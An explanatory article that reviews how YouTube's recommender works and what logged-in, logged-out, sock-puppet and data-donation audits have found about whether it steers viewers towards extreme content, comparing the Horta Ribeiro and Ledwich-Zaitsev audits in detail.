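# Does personalisation drive exposure to extreme content? What logged-in and logged-out audits of recommender systems have found

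## How viewing history, the current video and the wider catalogue each shape a recommendation

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user from a catalogue too large to browse. YouTube shows its recommendations mainly on the homepage, which users see before choosing a video, and in the "up next" list beside or after the video they are watching. In a post explaining how the system works, YouTube says these recommendations bring in more viewing than either search or subscriptions.

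Journalists and researchers have accused recommender systems of leading people to extreme material. Studies differ in what they count as extreme and in what they suspect is the cause. The system may record what a person watches and recommend more of it, or the links between videos may lead anyone who starts from certain videos to extreme material, whatever they watched before. Switching off personalisation would help in the first case but might do very little in the second.

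A recommendation is personalised if it depends on what the system has recorded about the user, above all their past viewing, and non-personalised if any user in the same place looking at the same item would get it.

### Candidates, then a ranking

YouTube's engineers describe their recommender as working in two stages. Covington and Adams (2016) set out this design in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, and later versions have kept it. The first stage, candidate generation, cuts the catalogue down to a few hundred videos using several algorithms side by side. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) lists these algorithms, and *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) quotes the list. One algorithm looks for videos on the same topics as the current video. Another retrieves videos that people have often watched together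 with it, and a separate model uses the sequence of videos in the user's own history. The second stage, ranking, scores each candidate and sorts the list.

YouTube's ranking serves several objectives at once, and the company says it uses clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube also overrides these signals to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without quite doing so. Human raters judge whether videos are borderline, and classifiers extend those judgements across the site. YouTube began demoting these videos in 2019, and reports a 70 per cent drop in US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. Audits of YouTube therefore measure the effects of company policy as well as the system's predictions, and a result from 2018 may not hold for 2020.

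A person with no viewing history still gets a full up-next list, because topic matching and co-viewing need only the current video as a starting point. The homepage has no current video, so without a history the system has much less information to use. The same is true of TikTok's For You feed, which starts as soon as the app opens.

### Links made by other viewers

Non-personalised recommendations still draw on other people's viewing. In *Up Next* (2014), Bendersky, Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues at Google describe the mechanism as a co-view graph. Each video is a node, and a link joins two videos that viewers often watch in the same session. The suggestions for a video come from its near neighbours in the graph. *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, a Google demonstration, describes a version that also accounts for order by counting how many users watched the candidate video right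 after the first one.

In YouTube's own example, if people who like certain tennis videos also enjoy jazz, the system may offer jazz to a tennis viewer who has never watched any. The recommendation is personalised if it depends on that viewer's recorded habits, and non-personalised if the jazz clip appears beside the tennis clip for everybody. Both draw on the viewing habits of the same tennis fans. If the system suggested a conspiracy channel in place of jazz, recommendations that take no account of the viewer could, as some researchers have argued, promote extremists.

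Co-viewing data are plentiful for popular videos but sparse for others. Bendersky and colleagues warn that, for videos with few views, the method may give spurious suggestions or none at all. They therefore added topic matching, which can relate two videos that nobody has watched together. In a live experiment on YouTube, the combination outperformed co-viewing alone, especially for new videos. The sparse data may matter a good deal for extreme content with small audiences, because a few devoted viewers can supply most of a video's co-viewing links.

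*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer model, now in production at YouTube, that adapts a large language model to the candidate stage. Each video gets a code, a short string of tokens computed from its content. The model uses a user's watch history and the context to generate the codes of the videos that the user is likely to engage with next. Co-viewing still matters, because training pushes videos that people watch together towards similar codes and pushes other videos apart. Other viewers' habits are therefore part of how the system represents each video, and a user cannot remove them by logging out or clearing their history.

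Outsiders can collect the system's recommendations, but they cannot see the co-view graph or the codes. They often draw the recommendations as a recommendation graph, in which videos or channels are the nodes and each recommendation is a directed link from one to another.

Popularity matters too. YouTube says it mattered most in 2008, when the system ranked videos by views to make one big "Trending" page. In 2014, Bendersky and colleagues still included popularity in the quality score they gave each candidate video, along with freshness and thumbs-up ratings.

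The effects of location and language are less clear. A system that recommends videos based on shared audiences will tend to sort them by language even if it isn't programmed to, since people mostly watch what they can understand. The closest test is *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026), which ran automated YouTube users in Kyrgyzstan, where parents worry that the site is teaching their children Russian. Results were similar in Bishkek, the mixed-language capital, and in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian, so location within the country seems to have made little difference. However, simulated children who had watched a run of Kyrgyz cartoons got fewer Kyrgyz-language recommendations while browsing than brand-new users did. These findings don't concern extreme content, but they suggest that a viewing history doesn't always lead to more recommendations like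 the videos already watched.

### History, structure and demand

A third explanation, besides history and structure, is that people watch extreme videos because they want to. YouTube favours this explanation, and its post cites published research as finding that its recommendations do not steer viewers towards extreme content and that political viewing on the site reflects preferences visible across people's online habits. The company has an obvious interest in this being true, but that doesn't make it false. People can reach extreme videos without a recommender, by subscribing to an extremist channel or following a link from a forum. YouTube also says that less than half of the views of borderline videos now come from recommendations of channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to.

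Meßmer and Degeling draw a similar distinction between the "filter bubble", in which algorithms narrow what people see, and the "echo chamber", in which people seek out the like-minded. They argue that researchers can blame the algorithm only if they rule out the individual's own preference. That is difficult with real users, because a watch history is both evidence of what a person likes and an input to the system. If a heavy viewer of extreme videos gets extreme recommendations, either explanation could apply. The system's structure also partly reflects demand, but from other users.

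Two quantities help to keep history and structure apart. Let *E*(*h*, *v*) be the share of recommended items that are extreme when a user with history *h* starts from video *v*, the seed video. Let *B* be a baseline, such as the extreme share of all views on the platform. Then:

- history effect = *E*(*h*, *v*) − *E*(none, *v*)
- structural effect = *E*(none, *v*) − *B*

In an example with invented numbers, extreme videos make up 2 per cent of all views, so *B* is 2 per cent. The history *h* consists of fifty extreme videos, and there are two seeds.

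| Seed video (all figures invented) | *E*(none, *v*) | *E*(*h*, *v*) | Structural effect | History effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 1% | 1% | −1 point | 0 points |
| Political commentary | 6% | 18% | +4 points | +12 points |

For a single seed, the contributions add up to the total by construction (2 + 4 + 12 = 18), but a contribution measured at one seed may not hold at another. With the cooking lesson as the seed, the history adds nothing. Without a history, moving to the political seed adds five points. Combining these two results predicts 6 per cent for a user with the history at the political seed, but the true figure is 18. The other 12 points come from the interaction between the history and the seed. A team that tested only cooking videos would therefore report that history has no effect, while a team that tested only political videos would report a large one, and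 both measurements would be correct.

*The Tree of Complexity*, a policy brief from the European think tank interface, used recommendations donated by YouTube users in Germany in 2021. One of its six seed videos, about alleged long-term effects of mRNA vaccines, produced a different pattern of recommendations from the other five. Of 3,506 users, 273 had three or more videos about natural healing, esotericism or vaccine scepticism among their top ten recommendations beside it. Two channels that had drawn the attention of the magazine *Der Spiegel* made up only about 3 per cent of the recommendations, but the wider group of videos was concentrated in certain users' lists. The brief does not establish that those users' histories were the reason.

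The choice of baseline can change the sign of a result. Suppose that in the example extreme videos made up 8 per cent of views *of political videos*. Against that baseline, the political seed has a structural effect of minus two points, which would mean the system steers newcomers away from extreme videos. Both baselines are valid, but they answer different questions, so a structural effect reported without its baseline means little.

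### What "logged out" can mean

Both formulas rely on "none" meaning no history, which logging out doesn't guarantee. YouTube has told users in its help pages that it bases recommendations on videos watched on that device even when they are signed out, and its page *View, delete or turn watch history on or off* explains how to pause or clear that record without signing in. A browser that keeps its cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a returning visitor, can therefore have a history without an account. Some experiments have found that cookies have much the same effect as an account.

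The German data suggest the opposite, at least for up-next recommendations. While participants were logged in, about half of the first ten suggestions came from channels they subscribed to or had watched before. According to interface, the suggestions appeared unrelated to their subscriptions or viewing history after they logged out, even though the browser session and its cookies stayed active. The share of suggestions from established news sources rose from 32 to 68 per cent.

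A clean browser, with a new profile and empty storage, comes much closer to having no viewing history. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) reports that in fresh profiles, the YouTube homepage offered no recommendations until at least one video had been watched. The researchers had each automated user watch a sports clip first, and YouTube then stored identifiers in the browser. A homepage audit done this way therefore begins with a history of one video. Engadget's *Stop getting bad YouTube recommendations with 4 simple steps* describes signed-out visitors seeing "broad appeal" videos. The two accounts conflict, perhaps because YouTube changed the homepage between them.

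Chouaki and colleagues tested whether browsing other websites affects YouTube's recommendations. Google has trackers on many news sites. After their automated users read news articles in Chrome with tracking allowed, the recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims (by 0.0134 on a measure of textual similarity with a maximum of 1). They saw no such rise in Brave, a browser that blocks trackers. The result is preliminary and the shift is tiny, but the user record that shapes recommendations may include more than videos.

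An account with a cleared watch history is still logged in and may keep its subscriptions. According to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations and search results*, deleting watch history and turning it off removes video recommendations from the Home feed, so an audit using such an account may have no homepage recommendations to measure. A new account is also logged in but has no past activity.

Mixing up these states distorts the estimates of both effects. In the invented example with the political seed, if leftover cookies raised the supposedly history-free figure from 6 to 12 per cent, the measured history effect would shrink from twelve points to six and the measured structural effect would grow from four to ten. Auditors would then attribute six points to the recommendation graph that came from the viewing record.

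### Scrapers, sock puppets and real users

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), quoting earlier work, defines an algorithm audit as querying a system repeatedly and systematically and inferring from the outputs how it works inside. A logged-out audit does this without an account, while a logged-in audit uses an account belonging to a researcher or an ordinary user.

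The method that needs the fewest resources is scraping, in which a program collects pages and the recommendations on them. Researchers can also request data through the platform's API, an official channel for software, but the platform decides what data to return, and this may differ from what users see. Both methods can map a recommendation graph with few resources, but Meßmer and Degeling point out that neither shows what a user with an existing profile would get. At best, they estimate *E*(none, *v*).

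To vary the history, researchers use sock puppets, which are automated browsers or accounts that imitate users. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) describes the usual procedure. Each puppet first watches a set of videos of one political leaning, called its training history. The researchers then record its homepage and follow a trail of up-next recommendations from a seed video. Because the researchers assign the history, users' own tastes can't explain a difference between trained and untrained puppets. In *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube*, Papadamou (2021) compared accounts with different histories, a browser without an account, and the API as separate conditions, and so didn't assume that the last two are interchangeable.

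A puppet that keeps its cookies while it follows a trail of recommendations adds to its history at every step, so by the tenth video even an untrained puppet has watched nine others. Puppets also behave as their programmers imagine people do, but few people watch a hundred political videos in a row and nothing else. Meßmer and Degeling add that some platforms may detect the puppets and treat them differently.

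In a data donation, real users volunteer to share what the platform shows them, often through a browser extension. Their histories are genuine, but volunteers are rarely typical, and researchers can seldom recover everything that a years-old account has watched. Donated data give *E*(*h*, *v*) for the histories that matter most, but the study must add a comparison without the history to get *E*(none, *v*) for the same seed.

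### Recommended, clicked, watched

*E* measures what the system recommends, not what people choose to watch. If two people each see a hundred recommendations, five of them extreme, *E* is 5 per cent for both, even if one ignores all five and the other clicks four and watches them to the end. Sock-puppet audits can't measure this difference, because the puppets' clicks are scripted.

Viewers also don't always watch the videos they click on. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who clicks on several videos that appear to be Wimbledon highlights but show people in their bedrooms talking about the match. The company added watch time to its signals in 2012 for this reason, and views promptly fell by 20 per cent. It later began to survey viewers on whether their time had been well spent.

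The three affect one another over time. People can click only on what they are shown, and Kumthekar and colleagues had to correct their ranking model for the bias this creates. Each video a user watches enters their history and can shape the next list of recommendations, so an effect of history may have started as the user's own demand.

Published figures often measure different points along this chain. YouTube's stated goal is to keep views of borderline content that come from recommendations below 0.5 per cent of all users' views on the site. An audit might find that 5 per cent of the videos recommended beside a seed video are extreme, but YouTube could still be meeting its goal if few people watch the seed video or few of its viewers click on the extreme recommendations.

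## Following YouTube's recommendations without an account

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020) tested a claim by journalists and non-profits that a "pipeline" on YouTube leads viewers from merely controversial channels to white supremacist ones. Between May and July 2019, they collected YouTube's recommendations for 349 channels without using an account.

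### Deciding which channels are extreme

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues sorted the channels into four groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose set of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss subjects like race and IQ without necessarily holding extreme views. The "Alt-lite" are right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists but often flirt with white supremacist ideas. The "Alt-right" support those ideas openly, for example by calling for a state for white people. Large media outlets, such as Vox and the *Guardian*, were the comparison group. Only the Alt-right channels count as extreme in this audit.

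The team found candidate channels in published lists, including one from the Anti-Defamation League, and through YouTube searches. They then added relevant channels that these linked to, and repeated that step once. For every channel that wasn't on the original lists, two of the researchers watched at least five minutes of content and chose a label. They chose the same label for 75.57 per cent of the channels (95 per cent confidence interval 67.5 to 82.5) and discussed the rest until they agreed. The final set had 85 Intellectual Dark Web channels, 112 Alt-lite, 84 Alt-right and 68 media.

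Disagreement on a quarter of the channels is a lot when the conclusions depend on the boundaries between groups. The researchers reserved the Alt-right label for the most extreme channels and put borderline Intellectual Dark Web channels in the Alt-lite. The Alt-lite group therefore included borderline cases from both sides, and some of its members are people whom other researchers call far right. A visitor who reached one of their channels would not count as having reached extreme content.

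### From recommendations to a graph

In 22 rounds, the team recorded the "related channels" that YouTube listed on each channel's page, and in 19 rounds they recorded the videos that it recommended beside the channels' videos. They used VPNs to make their computers appear to be in seven locations in the United States, Canada, Switzerland and Brazil. They visited the channels in random order so that one visit would not consistently affect the next.

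The researchers never logged in, so they concluded that their data contained no personalisation. This was correct for the related channels, since YouTube showed everyone the same list. It is less certain for the recommended videos. If a browser kept its cookies between pages, earlier visits could have affected later recommendations, and visiting pages in random order would have spread those effects across the data without removing them.

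The team collected 2,474,044 video recommendations but only 14,283 channel recommendations, which is about 650 a round, or roughly two for each channel.

They built a recommendation graph from each dataset. The nodes in both are channels, so a recommendation from one video to another becomes a link between the channels that posted them. Each link's weight is its share of all recommendations leaving the channel it starts from. They assigned all recommendations leading outside the 349 channels to one extra node called "Other".

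The table shows where recommendations from the three non-extreme groups led, according to Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. Each cell gives the percentage of channel recommendations, followed by the percentage of video recommendations.

| To | From Intellectual Dark Web | From Alt-lite | From media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual Dark Web | 52.78 / 19.03 | 13.69 / 2.46 | 4.94 / 0.31 |
| Alt-lite | 22.88 / 1.57 | 55.15 / 12.70 | 4.36 / 0.08 |
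| Alt-right | 0 / 0.03 | 3.38 / 0.13 | 0 / 0 |
| Media | 3.12 / 3.03 | 2.82 / 3.24 | 28.78 / 14.84 |
| Other | 21.23 / 76.35 | 24.96 / 81.47 | 61.92 / 84.77 |

### Five random steps

A link share covers only one click. To see where longer trails lead, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated 10,000 random walks from each starting group. Each walk starts on a channel in that group, chosen with probability proportional to its number of subscribers, and follows up to five links, each chosen at random according to the weights. The *reachability* of a group at step *k* is the percentage of walks that have visited at least one of its channels by that step.

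The link shares give a rough idea of how walks reach the Alt-right. An average Alt-lite channel sends 3.38 per cent of its channel recommendations to the Alt-right, so about 3.4 per cent of walks starting in the Alt-lite would get there on the first step. Another 55.15 per cent would move to a different Alt-lite channel and have the same chance on the second step, which adds 55.15% × 3.38% = 1.9 per cent, for a total of about 5.2 per cent. Neither the Intellectual Dark Web nor the media channels linked directly to the Alt-right, so every successful walk from the Intellectual Dark Web had to pass through the Alt-lite. The chance of doing that in two steps is 22.88% × 3.38%, or about 0.8 per cent.

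In the simulation, about 4 per cent of walks from the Alt-lite and about 1.5 per cent of walks from the Intellectual Dark Web had reached an Alt-right channel after five steps. The Alt-lite figure is lower than the two-step estimate, probably because the link shares count every channel equally, whereas the walks start more often on channels with more subscribers. The first step from the Intellectual Dark Web to the Alt-lite has a similar gap, with a link share of 22.88 per cent and a simulated chance of about 10 per cent. Some walks may also have ended early on channels whose pages listed no recommendations. If the weighting by subscribers is the main reason, the big channels, which have most of the viewers, had fewer links towards more extreme groups than the small ones did.

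With video recommendations, only about one in 2,000 walks from the Alt-lite reached an Alt-right channel, compared with one in 25.

The two simulations treated links to "Other" differently. On the channel graph, a walk stopped when it reached "Other". On the video graph, more than three quarters of all links led there, so the researchers barred the walker from following them. This kept the walker among political and media channels for all five steps, which should have made the Alt-right easier to find. A real visitor following video recommendations would usually have left the labelled channels on the first click. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues consider the channel simulation more realistic and give it more weight.

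Nobody knows what was in "Other". It could have been mostly music and cookery, or included extreme channels that the team's searches had missed. Missed extreme channels would matter more for videos, where "Other" received 81 per cent of the recommendations from Alt-lite channels. The way the team chose its channels also favours the channel graph, because they found some of the 349 by following related-channel links, and channels found that way are bound to be well connected by those links.

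### More than chance would give?

Whether 4 per cent of walks is a lot depends on the baseline. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but their appendix lists views by year, which allows a rough one. In 2018 the Alt-right had 1.8 per cent of the views of all the labelled channels. Of the Alt-lite's recommendations that stayed within the labelled channels, the Alt-right received 4.5 per cent of those for channels (3.38 out of 75.04) and 0.7 per cent of those for videos (0.13 out of 18.53). Subtracting the share of views gives a structural effect of +2.7 percentage points for channels and −1.1 for videos. Without the media outlets, the channel effect falls to under a point but stays positive, and the video effect stays negative.

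For visitors already on an Alt-lite page, the related-channels list seems to have over-recommended the Alt-right, while the video sidebar under-recommended it. Visitors on a media channel's page would have seen no Alt-right recommendations of either kind.

The links also ran in the other direction. Alt-right pages sent 42.94 per cent of their channel recommendations to the Alt-lite, which is far more than the 3.38 per cent coming back. This doesn't mean that the list mostly drew people away from extreme channels, because the Alt-lite had about ten times as many views. If people had clicked on related channels equally often in both groups, there would have been roughly 37 moves from the Alt-lite to the Alt-right for every 46 in the opposite direction. (The published row for the Alt-right adds up to 116.83 per cent, because the figure 25.73 appears twice, once for links to the Intellectual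 Dark Web and once for links within the Alt-right. Changing either one to 8.90 would fix the total, so the Alt-lite figure is probably sound.)

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues declined to make bold claims about whether the recommender steers people to extreme content, because they had only a snapshot of a system that changes constantly. They note that YouTube may have promoted the Alt-right more widely in earlier years, which is more plausible because YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019. They also say that results with personalisation could be completely different. *Algorithmic Extremism* (Ledwich and Zaitsev, 2019), another logged-out audit, concluded that YouTube's algorithm actively discourages radicalisation.

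A random walker also has no preferences, whereas later experiments have used simulated users who choose as a real viewer would.

The same paper also reports a finding about people who comment on videos, which is often confused with the audit. Of the users who commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017, and whom the team could still track in 2018, about 12 per cent commented on an Alt-right video in 2018. This is evidence that audiences move, but not that recommendations moved them, since the commenters might have followed a link from a forum or heard a guest on a podcast. Commenters also moved the other way. Of the trackable users who commented only on Alt-right videos in 2017, 45 per cent commented on an Alt-lite video in 2018.

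### A map of channels that was the same for everyone

The communication researchers Jonas Kaiser and Adrian Rauchfleisch had already mapped the related-channels lists on a much larger scale. These lists are close to an ideal test of structure because, although they changed daily, they were the same for all users, according to company information in BuzzFeed News' *How YouTube’s Channel Recommendations Push Users To The Fringe*. A person familiar with the algorithm told BuzzFeed News that it used topic overlap and data on which channels people watched in the same session. The lists were therefore a publicly visible, channel-level version of the co-view graph.

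In *How YouTube helps to unite the Right*, Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2018) built the American map from 1,356 channels: 329 from the right, 234 from the left, 543 belonging to parties and politicians, and the 250 most popular mainstream channels. They added 2,977 channels that the owners of these channels featured on their pages. Then they followed YouTube's recommendations for three steps and ended up with 13,529 channels. A similar procedure in Germany produced about 8,000.

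An algorithm found communities in the map by looking for groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest. Most of the groups had nothing to do with politics. One was for gaming, around the YouTuber PewDiePie, and others were for hip hop, sport and children's entertainment.

Kaiser and Rauchfleisch summarise the political groups in a later Brookings commentary, *How YouTube helps form homogeneous online communities*. In the United States they identified a small far-left community, a larger community of liberal and mainstream news, and a big one they called "Far-right & politics". The most recommended channels in the liberal community were CNN and the left-wing show The Young Turks. In the "Far-right & politics" community, the most recommended channel was that of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, followed by Styxhexenhammer666, whom they describe as a far-right libertarian,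 and then Fox News. In Germany they found a single political community, which included the country's main parties. Its most recommended channels were Der Volkslehrer, the Russian state broadcaster RT Deutsch, and a channel from the far-right party AfD. Der Volkslehrer was a far-right channel that featured Holocaust denial, and YouTube has since banned it.

Kaiser and Rauchfleisch count a recommendation to Styxhexenhammer666 as leading to the far right, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues put the channel in the Alt-lite, so their audit would not count the same recommendation as extreme. Labelling differences like this explain part of the difference in tone between the two studies.

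Popularity may explain why Jones's channel was the most recommended in its community. In 2018 it had more than 2 million subscribers, while Barack Obama's channel had 552,000 and the official Republican one had 38,000. Any system that links channels with shared audiences will give a channel of that size many links. More than 160 channels in the network recommended Jones, just over 1 per cent of the total. To show that YouTube recommended Jones more than his popularity would explain, one would need to compare his channel with others of similar popularity.

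BuzzFeed News reported a chain of recommendations from the same project in which the page for TEDx, which posts talks on science and ideas, recommended CNN, CNN's page recommended Fox News, and Fox News's page recommended Jones. This shows that a path existed, but not how likely visitors were to follow it. If each page had listed ten channels (an invented number) and visitors had picked one at random, only one in a thousand would have taken that route. The person familiar with the algorithm also pointed out that such paths lead from fringe channels to mainstream ones.

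Following enough links can lead to much of any large network. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2019), in *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole*, describe a map of 12,341 channels in Brazil, where they accidentally found a cluster of sexually suggestive channels. More than half of the other channels eventually led to the cluster, but most of those were more than ten clicks away. Few people are likely to click through ten channel pages in a row.

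### Links inside and outside a community

Kaiser and Rauchfleisch measured how closed their communities were with the E/I index, which compares external links, *E*, with internal ones, *I*. (This *E* has nothing to do with the *E*(*h*, *v*) used elsewhere.) *Krackhardt’s EI-index*, an online explainer, gives the formula:

E/I index = (*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*)

The index is −1 if every link stays inside the group and +1 if every link leaves it. In the data from Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 55.15 per cent of the Alt-lite's channel recommendations stayed in the Alt-lite and 44.85 per cent left, so the index is (44.85 − 55.15) / 100 = −0.10. For video recommendations it is +0.75, which makes the Alt-lite look very open. Almost all of that difference comes from recommendations to "Other". Without them, the index is −0.47 for channel recommendations and −0.37 for video recommendations, and the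 Alt-lite looks fairly closed in both graphs.

The index also depends on the size of the group. If a community contains a tenth of all channels and links form at random, nine tenths of its links will leave and the index will be +0.8, so a value of zero would mean a good deal of clustering. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch therefore compared their networks with random ones. The random networks had a larger share of links between communities, and in both countries most of YouTube's recommendations stayed inside the community they came from. Such comparisons need care because researchers often misinterpret the significance tests used with the index, according to a conference abstract, *The E-I index uncovered* (2025).

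A more basic problem is that Kaiser and Rauchfleisch found their communities by searching for groups with many internal links, and then measured how many of the links were internal. This makes communities look somewhat closed in almost any network, even a random one. The comparison with random networks is fair only if those networks were split into communities by the same method.

Even if the communities were as closed as they appear, this would not show that YouTube favours extremists, because gaming and hip hop formed closed communities too. Visitors to a closed far-right community will keep seeing links to far-right channels, but visitors to other closed communities will rarely see a link into it. The index describes what happens to people who are already in a community. In 2018 Kaiser and Rauchfleisch wrote that the algorithm was contributing to a filter bubble on the right, but in the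 later Brookings commentary they say only that closed communities are a precondition for one.

### How structure alone could promote extremists

Kaiser and Rauchfleisch nevertheless argue that a recommender can promote extremists without knowing anything about the person watching. In their account, far-right YouTubers appear on each other's shows, reply to each other's videos and talk to their commenters, while mainstream media rarely make anything specifically for YouTube. The far-right channels therefore come to share an audience, and the algorithm links them because of it. It groups channels by theme and language but can't distinguish news from punditry, or a conservative from a Holocaust denier, so it groups Fox News with Alex Jones. Channels that are already successful then get more recommendations and grow further. On subjects with little good material, the system recommends whatever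 exists.

Most of this fits what YouTube's engineers have published about co-viewing. The maps support the claim that the algorithm put conspiracy channels beside ordinary conservative ones on pages that looked the same to everyone. They don't show how many people clicked, or whether those people would have found Jones anyway. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch write that they can't estimate the algorithm's real impact. Their proposal that YouTube switch off recommendations for political content altogether goes far beyond that evidence.

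Kaiser and Rauchfleisch also noticed that the network's structure could change suddenly. The YouTuber Logan Paul had been among the most recommended channels in earlier versions of the American map. After an outcry over videos from a trip to Japan, his channel stayed in the network but was recommended less often. They think YouTube probably demoted it by hand. If so, the company could have done the same to Jones at any time, and the links reflected its decisions as well as viewers' habits.

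The related-channels list no longer exists. YouTube announced in *Heads up* (2019), a notice dated 13 May, that it would remove the list from channel pages on 16 May. It said the list appeared only on desktop computers, that few people used it, and that it expected no effect on traffic or subscriptions. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch point out that this happened while the *New York Times* was asking YouTube to comment on their findings in Brazil, and that the removal made their work impossible to repeat.

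It is also unclear how this date fits with the other audit, because Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they collected recommendations from May to July 2019 but don't date the channel rounds separately. They may have finished those rounds in the first half of May, or YouTube may have removed the list gradually.

If YouTube is right that few people used the list, the clearest evidence for a structural effect comes from a feature that mattered little to viewers. Reachability through the video sidebar, which was very important to viewers, was one in 2,000.

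### New browsers in Kyrgyzstan

The Kyrgyz audit by Escher and colleagues provides more recent evidence on structure, although it examined what they call colonial content (Russian-language videos in a former Soviet republic) rather than extreme content. They opened the YouTube homepage in 232 new browsers in Bishkek and 232 in Kochkor, with Kyrgyz set as the preferred language, and recorded the first six recommendations each time. The homepage evidently still offered videos to people with no history then. Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common in Bishkek. In Kochkor, the odds of a Russian video were 1.15 times those of a Kyrgyz one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, even though only 0.06 per cent of people in the surrounding region are native Russian speakers.

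Compared with the languages people speak in Kochkor, this is a very large structural effect in favour of Russian. Escher and colleagues argue that the supply of videos can't explain it, because English, the most common language on YouTube, would then have dominated. But demand from other viewers in the country could still explain it. During the team's earlier fieldwork with families in Bishkek, 70 of the 74 videos they saw children watching were in Russian. A homepage with as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones offers new users far less Russian than children there already watch. The children's viewing is an imperfect baseline, however, because YouTube's recommendations may have helped shape it.

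## A second logged-out audit that reached the opposite conclusion

Ledwich and Zaitsev also collected YouTube's recommendations without an account, but concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content. They posted their paper in December 2019, and the journal *First Monday* published it in 2020.

Ledwich and Zaitsev tracked 816 political channels, more than twice as many as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, and covered the American left as well as the right. A channel generally qualified if it had more than 10,000 subscribers and spent more than 30 per cent of its content on US politics or culture. They started from media-bias websites and earlier researchers' lists, then followed YouTube's recommendations until they stopped finding new channels that qualified. Every day, a program recorded the recommendations an anonymous viewer would see beside the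 channels' videos. They say this viewer had no watch history, but they don't explain how they kept the history empty as the program moved from page to page.

The two authors and a volunteer watched an average of more than 60 hours of video each and gave each channel up to four of 18 tags. A tag counted if at least two of the three chose it. They then merged the tags into 13 groups, plus a remainder. The groups closest to extreme content are "White Identitarian", which contains 37 channels that identify with the superiority of white people and Western civilisation, and "Conspiracy". The furthest from it is "Center/Left MSM", which covers mainstream media such as the *New York Times*. "Partisan Left" includes CNN and The Young Turks, while "Partisan Right" includes Fox News and the commentator Candace Owens.

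### Four claims and an estimate of traffic

Ledwich and Zaitsev tested four claims that they had distilled from journalism and earlier research:

1. Recommendations lead viewers of radical content to watch more of the same than they otherwise would.
2. The algorithm prefers right-wing content.
3. The algorithm exposes people to more extreme content than they would otherwise seek out.
4. The algorithm leads viewers of mainstream and centre-left channels to the extreme right.

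They judged the first claim partially supported and rejected the other three.

To do this they needed to know how often people see each recommendation, which only YouTube knows. They estimated it for every pair of videos and called the result impressions:

impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A) × views of A × 10

The estimate includes a factor of 10 because they counted the first ten recommendations beside each video. If a video gets 1,000 views a day and a tenth of its recorded recommendations lead to B, then B gets an estimated 1,000 impressions a day from that video (0.1 × 1,000 × 10).

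Adding these up by group and subtracting the flow in the opposite direction gives a net flow. These are some of the daily figures that Ledwich and Zaitsev report:

| Net flow from | To | Impressions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | Partisan Right | 5.5 million |
| Social Justice | Center/Left MSM | 5.2 million |
| Partisan Right | Partisan Left | 2.9 million |
| Right-leaning groups together | Partisan Right | 16.9 million |

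Weighting by views makes a big difference. Suppose conspiracy channels have 1 million views a day and Partisan Right channels have 10 million (both numbers invented), and each group sends a tenth of its recommendations to the other. The conspiracy channels then receive ten times as many impressions as they give. In the real data they give more than they receive, so the Partisan Right must send them a far smaller share of its recommendations than they send to the Partisan Right.

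If every group's recommendations are spread in proportion to views, the flow from A to B is 10 × (A's views) × (B's views) ÷ (all views). The flow from B to A is the same, so the net flow is zero. The measure's built-in baseline is therefore a group's share of all views, which is also the baseline behind the structural effect. Conspiracy channels fell well short of that share. Both they and the White Identitarian channels received almost no recommendations from the rest of the network, and few of their own recommendations led to other channels in the same group.

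Mainstream outlets benefited most from the recommendations. Of the recommendations from Center/Left MSM channels, 51 per cent stayed within that group, 18.2 per cent went to the Partisan Left and 11 per cent to the Partisan Right. Fox News received more than half of the recommendations from other channels to the Partisan Right. The recommendations disadvantaged independent YouTubers on the left as well as the right, which is the best evidence against the second claim.

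The conclusion does not easily explain why conspiracy channels got about twice as many views as White Identitarian ones while receiving, by this estimate, almost no recommendations. Their viewers may have subscribed, searched or followed links from other sites, in which case the recommender did not drive those views. Or YouTube may have recommended the channels to people who had already watched similar ones, which a logged-out audit could not detect.

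### Why the two audits disagree

The two audits disagree much less when compared on the same feature. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' simulated visitors reached Alt-right channels through the related-channels list, but almost none reached them through the video sidebar. Ledwich and Zaitsev recorded only video recommendations. Both teams therefore found that the sidebar would rarely show someone without a history a link to a white supremacist channel.

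Differences in labelling explain some of the remaining disagreement. In the other audit, nearly every path to the Alt-right started from or ran through the Alt-lite, a group that has no equivalent in Ledwich and Zaitsev's audit. Their Anti-SJW group (critics of "social justice warriors") overlaps heavily with the Intellectual Dark Web, and other right-wing commentators are spread over several groups. A recommendation from Fox News to Candace Owens stays inside the Partisan Right, so the flows between groups wouldn't show any drift towards harder-line commentators within that group.

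Ledwich and Zaitsev's "non-political" category is also a problem, because it consists of channels that fell outside their labelled categories. They report that large numbers of recommendations went from White Identitarian channels to this group, and they interpret this as YouTube steering viewers towards less contentious material. The group probably does contain a lot of music and sport, but it could also contain white nationalist channels with too few subscribers to qualify, and recommendations to those would count as steering people away from extremism. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had the same problem with their "Other" node, but they didn't draw a reassuring conclusion from it.

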